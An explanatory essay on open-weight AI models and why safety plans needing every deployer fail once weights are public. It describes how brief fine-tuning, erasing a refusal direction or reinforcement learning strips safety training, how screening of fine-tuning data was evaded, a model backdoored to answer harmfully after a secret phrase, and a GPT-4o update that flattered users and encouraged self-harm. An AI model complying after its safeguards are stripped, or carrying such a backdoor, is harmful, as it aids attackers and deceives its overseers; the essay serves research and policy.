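# Open-weight AI models and the limits of universal safeguard adoption

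## Why some safety plans need every deployer, and what changes when weights are public

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download and, with enough hardware, run and modify. The weights are the numbers a neural network learns during training, billions of them in a large language model, and they determine how it turns a question into an answer. A closed model's weights stay with its developer, the organisation that trained it, and everyone else uses the model by sending requests to a service.

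Open weights matter because some plans for making advanced AI safe assume that everyone who runs a powerful model will use the available safety techniques. A deployer is anyone who runs a model, whether or not they trained it. A closed model's only deployer is usually its developer, though it may have a few if cloud companies also host it. An open-weight model can have thousands of deployers, and its developer may never learn who they are.

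People often call such models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, produced that framework together. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into seven grades of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to full releases of weights, code and data. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight. GPT-5 counts as closed even though customers can fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of their own examples), because the fine-tuning runs on a service OpenAI controls.

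Developers have good reasons to release weights. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so without releases most universities and small companies would have nothing comparable to study or build on. Users who run a model on their own machines can also keep sensitive data there. But a developer can't undo a release, whereas one that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

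### What a download leaves in place

Developers protect closed models in several layers. Safety training changes the model's weights so that it, for instance, refuses requests for help with a weapon. The other layers are deployment-time safeguards, which the developer runs outside the model. The developer filters inputs and outputs, monitors for patterns of abuse, and can ban accounts, patch flaws or take the model offline.

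A developer can publish filters alongside the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think this is worth doing but add that anyone who has the model can trivially switch the filters off. Safeguards that depend on the developer seeing the traffic are lost entirely when others run the model themselves.

| Layer | Closed model | After download |
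|---|---|---|
| Safety training | In the weights | Remains, though the deployer can train it away |
| Input and output filters | Developer runs them on every request | Optional |
| Usage monitoring | Developer watches for abuse | Lost to the developer; optional for the deployer |
| Customer checks and account bans | Developer can turn a user away | Lost to the developer |
| Patches and updated safeguards | Developer applies them for everyone | Optional |
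| Withdrawal of the model | Developer can end access | Lost for every copy already made |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the last row with two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A hosting site can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can run it or post it somewhere else.

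Safety training is the only layer in the table that stays on unless the deployer removes it, which takes a modest amount of further training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that someone with the weights can also merge the model with others, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, put it inside an autonomous agent with access to tools, and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge.

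### The alignment tax

A deployer who can switch a safeguard off will want to know what they lose by leaving it on. This loss is usually called the alignment tax. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term in a 2019 talk and credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", where the alternative is an AI that is more competent but tries less reliably to do what its user wants.

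LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page counts extra developer time, extra computing power and lost performance as part of the tax, along with money. The tax could be zero, in which case nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, or aligning a system could remove all of its performance, leaving a choice between unaligned AI and none. The real figure is presumably somewhere between. Christiano's two responses are getting the relevant actors to accept the tax and finding methods that reduce it.

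Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the tax into a formal model of developers racing to build a dangerous technology. Each developer splits its computing power between performance and safety, and the safety of its system is

s = A · Xᵅ · p⁻ᶿ

Here s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, X is the computing power it uses for safety, p is the system's performance, and A and α describe how productive that computing power is. The exponent θ measures the tax. With θ = 1 and α = 0.5, a developer that doubles performance has to quadruple the computing power it uses for safety to keep the same odds. With θ at zero or below, there is no tax. This may roughly describe self-driving cars, since few people will buy one that crashes, even if it otherwise performs well. The formula's form is based on measured trends in how performance grows with computing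 power. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is much less research on whether safety grows in the same way.

The tax matters most in a slow multipolar takeoff, a scenario in which AI grows powerful over years and no single actor dominates. Every developer and deployer then decides separately whether to accept the tax, and decides again with each new model. They will disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and some will accept more risk than others for profit or an edge over a rival. Anyone who avoids the tax can put the saved resources into capability. A single dominant actor is under much less pressure to do so. In the model, if one developer gets computing power cheaply enough, its rivals can no longer compete, so it can be both fast and careful, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero. However, the model assumes that every competitor builds its own system, so it doesn't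 account for a laggard who downloads someone else's.

That laggard faces an unusual version of the tax because the developer has already paid for the safety training. Keeping it costs the deployer nothing up front, and removing it takes some work. The deployer still pays for the computing power and staff time that filters and monitoring require, and loses useful answers when the model wrongly refuses requests. For an ordinary business, these burdens may be small. But for somebody who wants precisely the answer the model refuses to give, the safeguard removes the whole reason for using the model, and better alignment methods will not reduce that loss.

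### The argument against relying on universal adoption

Universal adoption is the condition that every deployer of sufficiently capable AI uses the required safety techniques. The case against plans that rely on it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety requires universal adoption.
2. If the weights of a sufficiently capable model are public, any deployer can decline the safeguards.
3. Some deployer will decline.
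4. So if such weights are public, the plan fails.

These plans concern "sufficiently capable" models, meaning those that could do catastrophic damage. Users routinely strip the safeguards from today's open models without catastrophe, but that doesn't refute the argument that the plans need every deployer to take part.

Premise 3 is the hardest to deny. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Even very high compliance would not help much. Suppose, for illustration, that each deployer independently has a 99% chance of adopting the safeguards. The chance that 200 deployers all adopt them is 0.99^200, or about 13%. For 1,000 deployers, it is about 0.004%. For a 50% chance that all 1,000 adopt them, each would need about a 99.93% chance of doing so.

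The assumption that deployers decide independently is doubtful, because they copy each other's settings, rent from the same hosting companies and are subject to the same laws. If all 1,000 deployers followed the choices of ten hosting companies, and each company independently adopted the safeguard with probability 0.99, the chance of full adoption would be about 90%.

Sharing has the opposite effect, because one refusal makes later ones easier. Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can strip the safeguards from a frontier model and post the result, which ordinary users can then download and run without knowing how to fine-tune. The 0.99 figure therefore starts to fall. The number of people able to remove safeguards will also understate the number who end up running a model without them.

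### Weakest link, total effort, best shot

Premise 1 is much less secure than premise 3, and the model by Jensen and colleagues shows why. In their main version, any developer can cause a disaster, so the individual chances of safety multiply, as in the adoption example. With 200 developers at 0.99 each, the overall chance of safety is 13%. In an alternative version, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, so the overall chance is an average of the individual chances, weighted by each developer's chance of winning. For the same 200 developers, behaving the same way, it is 99%.

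In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew a distinction that applies here. The supply of a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it, can depend on the smallest contribution, the sum of all contributions, or the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, explains the three cases with a city's defences. If the wall is only as good as its lowest point, the city's safety depends on the builder who does the least. If safety depends on the total work put into the wall, each builder helps a little. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder is enough.

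AI safety plans divide along the same lines. If a model stripped of its safeguards could guide a small group through making a pandemic virus, a single deployer who declines the safeguards can undo everyone else's precautions, so the plan needs every deployer. Fraud and routine hacking look more like the total-effort case. The harm grows with the number of unprotected systems, so a plan that reaches most deployers achieves most of its aim. A plan that needs only the leaders must assume that the best aligned systems can protect everyone else, for instance by finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Premise 1 is true only of the virus case, and a realistic plan will have to deal with all three cases at once.

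Varian also analyzes how adding participants affects reliability when they all value it equally but some find the work harder than others. Under total effort, the system becomes more reliable because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the work easy. In the weakest-link case, it becomes less reliable because a larger group is also more likely to include someone who finds the work hard. Open release increases the number of deployers, so it does the most harm to safety plans that need all of them to take part.

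The weakest-link case has a more hopeful result when the participants all have the same costs and the same stake in success. They can then settle on the level of effort that is best for the group, because anyone who slacks brings down the whole system and gains nothing. These conditions could hold for a few leading laboratories that all fear the same disaster. They are a poor description of everyone with an internet connection, since some of those people would like the system to fail. Varian has to model attackers separately for that reason.

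### Where the four positions part

One response to the argument is to deny premise 1, as Astral Codex Ten's August 2026 blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* does for the danger of an AI takeover. It puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones. If the closed models were aligned and the open ones dangerous, the closed ones would have those months to warn people and prepare, and defenders would keep an advantage afterwards. In Hirshleifer's terms this is a best-shot plan. Its weakness is that it depends on aligned closed models, and the same post concedes that nobody yet knows how to align AI.

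People who want to limit release accept all three premises and try to prevent the condition in the conclusion from being met. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes leaving less capable models open and keeping the weights of the top tier closed. A single developer can defeat this policy by publishing a top-tier model, so it depends on every developer of such models instead of every deployer. But there are far fewer developers than deployers, so by the adoption arithmetic this is a large improvement.

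People who hold that open release spreads safety can accept this whole argument and still reject the policy others draw from it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) grants that fine-tuning removes a model's guardrails with minimal computing power, but its subtitle warns that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. An industry letter of July 2026, signed by 235 companies according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), makes the related point that closed models can also be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. This is a fair objection to the view that closed weights guarantee universal adoption, but its strength depends on how often closed models fail in these ways. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case of the worst such failure, theft of the weights, as of December 2025.

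The remaining position disputes premise 2. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filter dangerous material out of a model's pretraining data, so that the weights never contain the knowledge later safeguards would have to protect. A deployer could still run the model without any filters or monitors, but would gain less by doing so. Casper and colleagues find that filtering training data gives lasting protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when the aim is to shape behavior, such as a model's readiness to refuse harmful requests. For behavioral safeguards, whether premise 2 holds depends on how easily a deployer can undo safety training.

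## How a little further training removes safety training

Anyone who has a model's weights can undo its safety training with a little further training, using the same procedure the developer used but with a different goal. They don't need to teach the model anything new, because safety training changes when a model uses its knowledge and leaves most of that knowledge in place.

### One procedure, used three times

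A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training changes those probabilities by adjusting the model's weights. A training program feeds the model a passage, checks the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and computes the gradient. For each weight, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would have made that token more likely. The program moves every weight a small step in that direction and goes on to the next passage.

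Pretraining is the first use of this procedure and by far the largest, covering trillions of tokens. Knowing some chemistry makes it easier to predict the next word of a chemistry textbook, so the model picks up facts and skills as it trains. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that this knowledge is hard to remove later. Developers call the resulting model a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so it will often give burglary advice when asked.

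In safety training, which comes next, the developer writes examples of the model refusing harmful requests, or asks people to rate the model's answers and trains it toward the ones they prefer. This takes a tiny amount of data compared with pretraining. The developer usually doesn't want to delete the underlying knowledge, because a model that refuses to help a poisoner should still be able to help a toxicology student.

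Fine-tuning by a deployer is the third use. The deployer collects some requests, pairs each with the answer they would like, and starts from the developer's finished weights. The program then adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ)

Here θ is the full set of weights, uᵢ is the i-th request, aᵢ is the answer the deployer wants, and p is the probability that the model gives that answer. The loss falls as the desired answers become more likely. An answer with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9.

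The formula has no term for safety, so the effect of minimizing the loss depends on the desired answers. Training on refusals is a form of safety training, training on loan decisions produces a loan assistant, and training on harmful answers produces a model that gives harmful answers.

### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how few examples it takes to remove safety training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers adapt for a fee, and a small chat version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests they had written, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

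| Model | Fine-tuning examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 | 10 harmful | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 | 100 harmful | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmless general instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2 | Harmless general instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. The same number of examples took five updates to the weights of Llama 2. These runs largely removed safety training for which OpenAI and Meta had used thousands of examples or more.

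None of the test requests appeared among the training examples, and ten examples can't teach a model how to do harm in 11 areas. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI concludes that fine-tuning removed the guardrails broadly and exposed behavior that was already there. However, the scores measure only willingness to comply. A 5 means that GPT-4 judged the answer a clear breach of policy, and nobody checked whether the instructions would have worked.

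These were 2023 models, but removing safeguards still takes little effort. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that current safeguards can be removed in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist further training, but *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 100 examples can reverse one prominent family of them.

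### The first few words carry most of the safety

A year later, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offered an explanation for these small numbers. It found that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins.

The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.5 and the rest a combined probability of 0.2, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.1. Safety training could cut the first token's probability to 0.0001 and leave the rest unchanged, which would reduce the whole answer's probability to 0.00002. The model now looks very safe, but if anything restores the opening, the rest is as likely to follow as it was before safety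 training.

Qi and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this. They first took base models, which had no safety training, and supplied the opening words of a refusal. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests without these words, and to between 2.1% and 16.4% with them, depending on the wording. The model had learned in pretraining that text that starts by declining usually goes on declining. So a developer can get most of the measurable benefit of safety training just by making the model likely to open with a refusal. Consistent with this, the safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases.

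They also measured how much the base and safety-trained models' probabilities differed at each token of a harmful answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was five tokens long, the safety-trained Llama 2 continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time.

Ordinary training methods make this outcome likely. People who write example answers don't start explaining a crime and then refuse halfway through. When the developer trains on ratings instead, the model soon learns to refuse from the first word, so raters rarely get to mark down the later part of a harmful answer.

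This shallowness also explains why safety training can be removed so quickly. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, an opening with a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to it, far more than a likely token does. Large losses produced large gradients in the experiment, so fine-tuning on harmful answers had the strongest effect on the same few tokens that safety training had changed. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

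Developers can make safety training affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of a model's training examples, which suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. Such a model is harder to trick with a prompt, but resisting prompts is a weaker test than resisting someone who has the weights. Qi and colleagues also built a version of Llama 2 whose safety training reached further into its answers, and harmful fine-tuning still broke that training.

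### A single direction inside the model

After the experiments on models' opening words, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied what happens inside models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. As a model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular pattern of numbers going up and down together.

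Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a single direction in the model's internal activations that largely governed refusal. When they erased this direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered many of them. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests too, in one case a request to list the health benefits of yoga. They also used the direction to disable refusal permanently, without further training or any examples of harmful answers, and with little effect on the model's other abilities.

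Later work has complicated the idea of a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Similarly, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a harmful answer gets longer, the model's internal activity marks it as harmful more and more clearly, even while the model keeps writing.

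In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for different kinds were related but clearly distinct, with most pairs scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests.

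The 2024 title is therefore too broad if it refers to every kind of refusal. But strengthening any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect, which was to make the model refuse more of everything. Joad and colleagues compare this to turning one shared knob. For someone who wants to remove a safeguard, this shared effect matters more than the finer structure behind it. The newer work explains refusal better but doesn't make it any harder to remove.

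### The safety gap

If safety training leaves knowledge in place, tests of the finished model will understate what a copy stripped of its safeguards can do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, presents a toolkit for measuring the difference. It removes a model's safeguards, then runs the same tests on the original and the stripped copy.

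One test measures compliance. It consists of 1,111 requests for help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and the score is the share that the model answers instead of refusing. Another measures knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related science and computing. These questions are harmless in themselves, so even a cautious model will answer them. Dombrowski and colleagues then multiply the two scores:

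effective dangerous capability = accuracy on the knowledge questions × compliance rate

The safety gap is this product for the stripped copy minus the product for the original. For example, two hypothetical models might each answer 4% of dangerous requests before their safety training is removed and 90% after. The small one gets 50% of the knowledge questions right and the large one gets 80%.

| | Small model | Large model |
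|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.02 | 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.03 |
| Stripped copy | 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 |
| Safety gap | 0.43 | 0.69 |

Dombrowski and colleagues studied ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. One of their methods for removing safety training was to fine-tune the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while copies without safety training complied with up to 95%. Removing the safety training hardly changed accuracy on biology questions, but accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. The gap in dangerous capability between the originals and the altered copies therefore widened as the models grew, although someone who tested only the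 originals would find them about equally safe.

For most of the models, compliance with dangerous requests was near zero before the safeguards were removed and near its maximum afterward, so the widening gap mostly reflected differences in knowledge. The main exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which complied much more often than related models even before removal. Larger models were not noticeably better at keeping their safeguards, so a copy with its safeguards removed was about as dangerous as its knowledge allowed.

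The formula overstates the dangerous capability of weak models. Each question offers four choices, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25% by guessing, and a stripped copy that complied 90% of the time would get a dangerous capability of about 0.23. Correcting for guesses would widen the relative gap between small and large models. For the invented pair, the large stripped model would score 2.2 times as high as the small one instead of 1.6 times.

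Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two model families, and that their formula would overstate the danger if a model knew the answers to harmless science questions but did worse on dangerous ones. Copies stripped of their safety training by fine-tuning also typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower for the quality of their answers to trivia questions, although the loss was smaller in larger models. Removing safety training through the refusal direction did not cause this loss.

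When the toolkit appeared in July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were testing versions of their own models with the safety training removed. OpenAI did so a month later. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company fine-tuned private copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology, chemistry and hacking. It concluded that even these copies stayed below its "High" capability level. Such a test is a better basis for a release decision than a refusal rate, because it assumes that the safety training will be removed. But it can only use the methods available at the time, and the weights stay public as methods improve.

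### Losing safeguards by accident

For the last two rows of the 2023 table, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions of the kind a business might use, with no harmful examples. Harmful answers still became much more common, though the effect was weaker than with harmful data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the same pattern for models trained on school mathematics problems, where refusals weakened substantially but less than after deliberately harmful training.

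More recent results are worse. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models with seven to eight billion parameters on just 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in a Llama 3.1 model and from 7.3% to 63.6% in a Qwen 2.5 model. It also rose, from 0% to 59.6%, in a version of the Llama model that had first received extra safety training on about 10,000 more refusals.

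The difference from 2023 may be partly due to how the researchers trained the models. Guo and colleagues made larger changes at each update, and Qi and colleagues had already noticed that more aggressive training does more damage. A lighter form of fine-tuning, which limits how the model can change, also did far less harm. With it, the Llama model gave harmful answers only 2.4% of the time after 100 examples, though this rose to 44.8% after 5,000. The Qwen model's rate was only 9.1% after 5,000. In *RefusalGuard*'s mathematics experiment, the same lighter method still caused substantial damage, so a deployer can't rely on it to preserve safety training.

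Researchers disagree about why harmless examples do this. One theory is that some of them push the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by selecting the 100 examples that conflicted least. Harmful answers were usually less common than with random examples, but their rate still exceeded 52% in every case, so conflict can't fully explain the effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists another proposal, "elasticity", which holds that pretraining involved so much more data than safety training that any further training tends to pull the model back toward its earlier behavior.

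*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Early updates may avoid the parts of the weights that matter for safety, but the shape of the loss gradually causes later updates to change them. Under the paper's assumptions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so twice as much training does 16 times the damage. The measurements by Guo and colleagues are a weak test of this because ordinary fine-tuning had already done most of its damage by the hundredth example.

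Their own explanation is that the model still detects harm but no longer acts on it. They measured how strongly each layer of the eroded Llama model favored refusing or complying. The preference for refusing still grew in the later layers, but the preference for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the final layer's activity from the intact model into the eroded one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. A figure that high is unsurprising, because a model computes its output directly from the final layer, so copying that layer should carry over nearly everything.

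Repairing the models' safety training provides better evidence for Guo and colleagues' explanation. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back down to 0% after further training on 100 examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. Ten examples could hardly have taught a model from scratch which requests are harmful. The knowledge losses were also smaller than the safety losses, though not trivial. On a broad test of academic subjects, the Llama model fell from 69% to 55% and the Qwen model from 74% to 70%. Guo and colleagues did not test larger models, so how well their explanation applies to them is unknown.

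A well-meaning deployer can thus repair the damage easily, but only after noticing it. *SafeTune* (2026) describes an assistant for judging credit risk, fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. The assistant improved at its job, and its refusal rate on general safety tests fell by only 4 points. On tests written for lending, however, it refused none of the prompts that pressed it to break fair-lending rules, and 96% of its responses justified decisions by attributes such as sex or religion.

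Results for medical models are more mixed. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1, gave unsafe responses 59.6 percentage points more often than the model it came from. Another, Aloe, gave them 35.8 points less often. Aloe's makers had included safety examples in the training data, and its base model already gave unsafe responses 59.7% of the time, so it had less safety to lose. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports nearly the reverse, with UltraMedical models safer than their originals and Aloe less safe. The direction of the change evidently depends on which harms a test covers and which model serves as the comparison. Being larger does not seem to protect a model, at least in the one pair that *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compares. Medical fine-tuning lowered the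 safety score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by 1.10 points and that of a 32-billion-parameter one by 1.55.

A plan that needs universal adoption must also account for deployers who erode safeguards by accident, whom the adoption arithmetic left out. These deployers have not declined the safeguards and would truthfully report that they use a safety-trained model. Some will also publish their versions, and Dombrowski and colleagues note that people with worse intentions can then use them. A ban on removing safeguards would not reach this group unless it also required tests suited to the new use after every round of fine-tuning. Testing only refusals, which are the easiest thing to test, would not be enough, because narrow fine-tuning can also cause misbehavior in areas unrelated to the training data.

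### Fine-tuning a closed model

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, lost its safeguards at least as easily as Llama 2 did. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that limits on releasing weights miss the real weakness, which affects any model that customers can fine-tune. The paper is right about the mechanism, since the loss function is the same whoever owns the computer. But a customer who fine-tunes a closed model sends the examples to the provider and never receives the weights, so the provider can intervene at several points.

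A provider that hosts fine-tuning can inspect the training examples. Microsoft screens customers' training data automatically and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It then tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. After deployment, the provider's filters and monitoring can still run, even if fine-tuning has removed the model's own refusals.

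These checks are unreliable. In the 2023 experiments, OpenAI's screening stopped none of the 100 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no overtly harmful content, and these raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behavior. One version they trained gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of plain requests but to 63.3% of requests that included a secret phrase. They told OpenAI their results before publishing, so its defenses may have improved since.

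A provider that doubts its checks can also stop offering fine-tuning. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and on January 6, 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers. The company's notice does not give safety as the reason. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models, so OpenAI can decide when every altered copy of its closed models stops working.

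## The case for limiting which weights are released

People who want to limit releases point out that nobody can recall published weights. If a safety plan needs every deployer to use safeguards, and deployers can remove the ones that come with the weights, then the decision whether to publish is the last chance to ensure that they all do.

### More actors, and less careful ones

The worry that too many actors will have dangerous AI predates today's open models. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people can't simply decide not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the hardware is everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, followed by weaker and weaker actors with smaller shares of the world's computing power. If all the powerful actors held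 back, they would delay the point at which weaker ones could destroy the world but not prevent it, unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere.

Yudkowsky has in mind people who build such systems themselves, but downloading one takes far fewer resources. Publishing the weights removes the two-year gap, because laggards get the leader's result on the day of release instead of waiting for better chips and methods. By the same argument, limits on release can only preserve that gap. They don't stop weak actors from eventually training a dangerous model of their own. Yudkowsky's remedy is for someone to use a powerful aligned AI to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one, and he doubts that anyone is on course to do this.

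Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains why the number of organizations with powerful AI matters. They will form different beliefs about whether their systems are safe, and will accept different amounts of risk for profit or power. With enough of them, some will be overconfident or reckless even if most are careful. He compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the object is worth. Decisions about releasing weights look similar. If ten developers hold equally capable models and each publishes its weights when it judges the danger acceptable, the developer that most underestimates the danger decides for all ten, even if their estimates are right on average.

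Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. If alignment turns out to be easy, everyone's systems will be safe. And drug companies race to be first without abandoning safety, possibly because regulation, liability and customers hold them to a minimum standard. He treats the outcome for AI as an empirical question. But regulation, liability and customer pressure work on organizations that someone can find and sue. They apply much better to a developer than to an anonymous person with a downloaded copy, which is a reason to put controls at the point of release.

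AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* raises a similar concern more tentatively. For the world to become suddenly vulnerable, individuals would have to gain access to much more computing power, and unsafe AGI would have to remain much easier to build than safe AGI. The essay suggests secrecy and information security as possible responses, but leaves open whether this scenario deserves separate attention.

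### A ban and a threshold

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a limit on release that would not affect most open models. They expect the major powers to deter each other from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage. They argue that such threats are less effective against terrorists, whose behavior is harder to predict, so states must restrict what terrorists can obtain. States would do this by tracking AI chips, securing weights and research secrets, and building safeguards into publicly available models.

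Some advocates of limiting releases compare the weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction to a bioweapons "cookbook", which nobody can withdraw once it is public. They think publishing such weights may be a far greater threat than losing them to a rival superpower's spies, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make a bioweapon. So they don't recommend security tight enough to keep out a superpower. Such security could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend.

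One proposal is an international agreement, inspired by the Biological Weapons Convention, not to release the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist. A working virologist could still use such a model through a hosted service after an identity check. The aim is to give governments time to make infrastructure more resilient and stockpile protective equipment.

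The difference between a ban and a threshold came into public dispute in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the trigger was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, and dozens of companies signed the industry letter defending them. Anthropic didn't sign, and some accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

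Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that the company had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about cyberattacks or bioweapons, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be behind them. He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He notes that open weights may carry more risk, but he would use the tests to determine whether they do.

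Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in where any limit is set. Amodei doesn't specify where that should be. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add filters, monitor users more closely and try again. An open developer can't rely on either measure after release. The same test for everyone could therefore restrict open models much more, although people who favor limits would say this reflects a real difference in risk.

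### Testing the copy an attacker would use

A threshold for releasing weights should be based on what a model can do after someone has tried to make it dangerous. OpenAI tested this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 and concluded that even the altered copies stayed below its "High" capability level. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the tests.

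Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing power. This adversary couldn't train a comparable model from scratch but could do substantial further training on a finished one. The researchers then simulated such an attack with OpenAI's own tools. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities.

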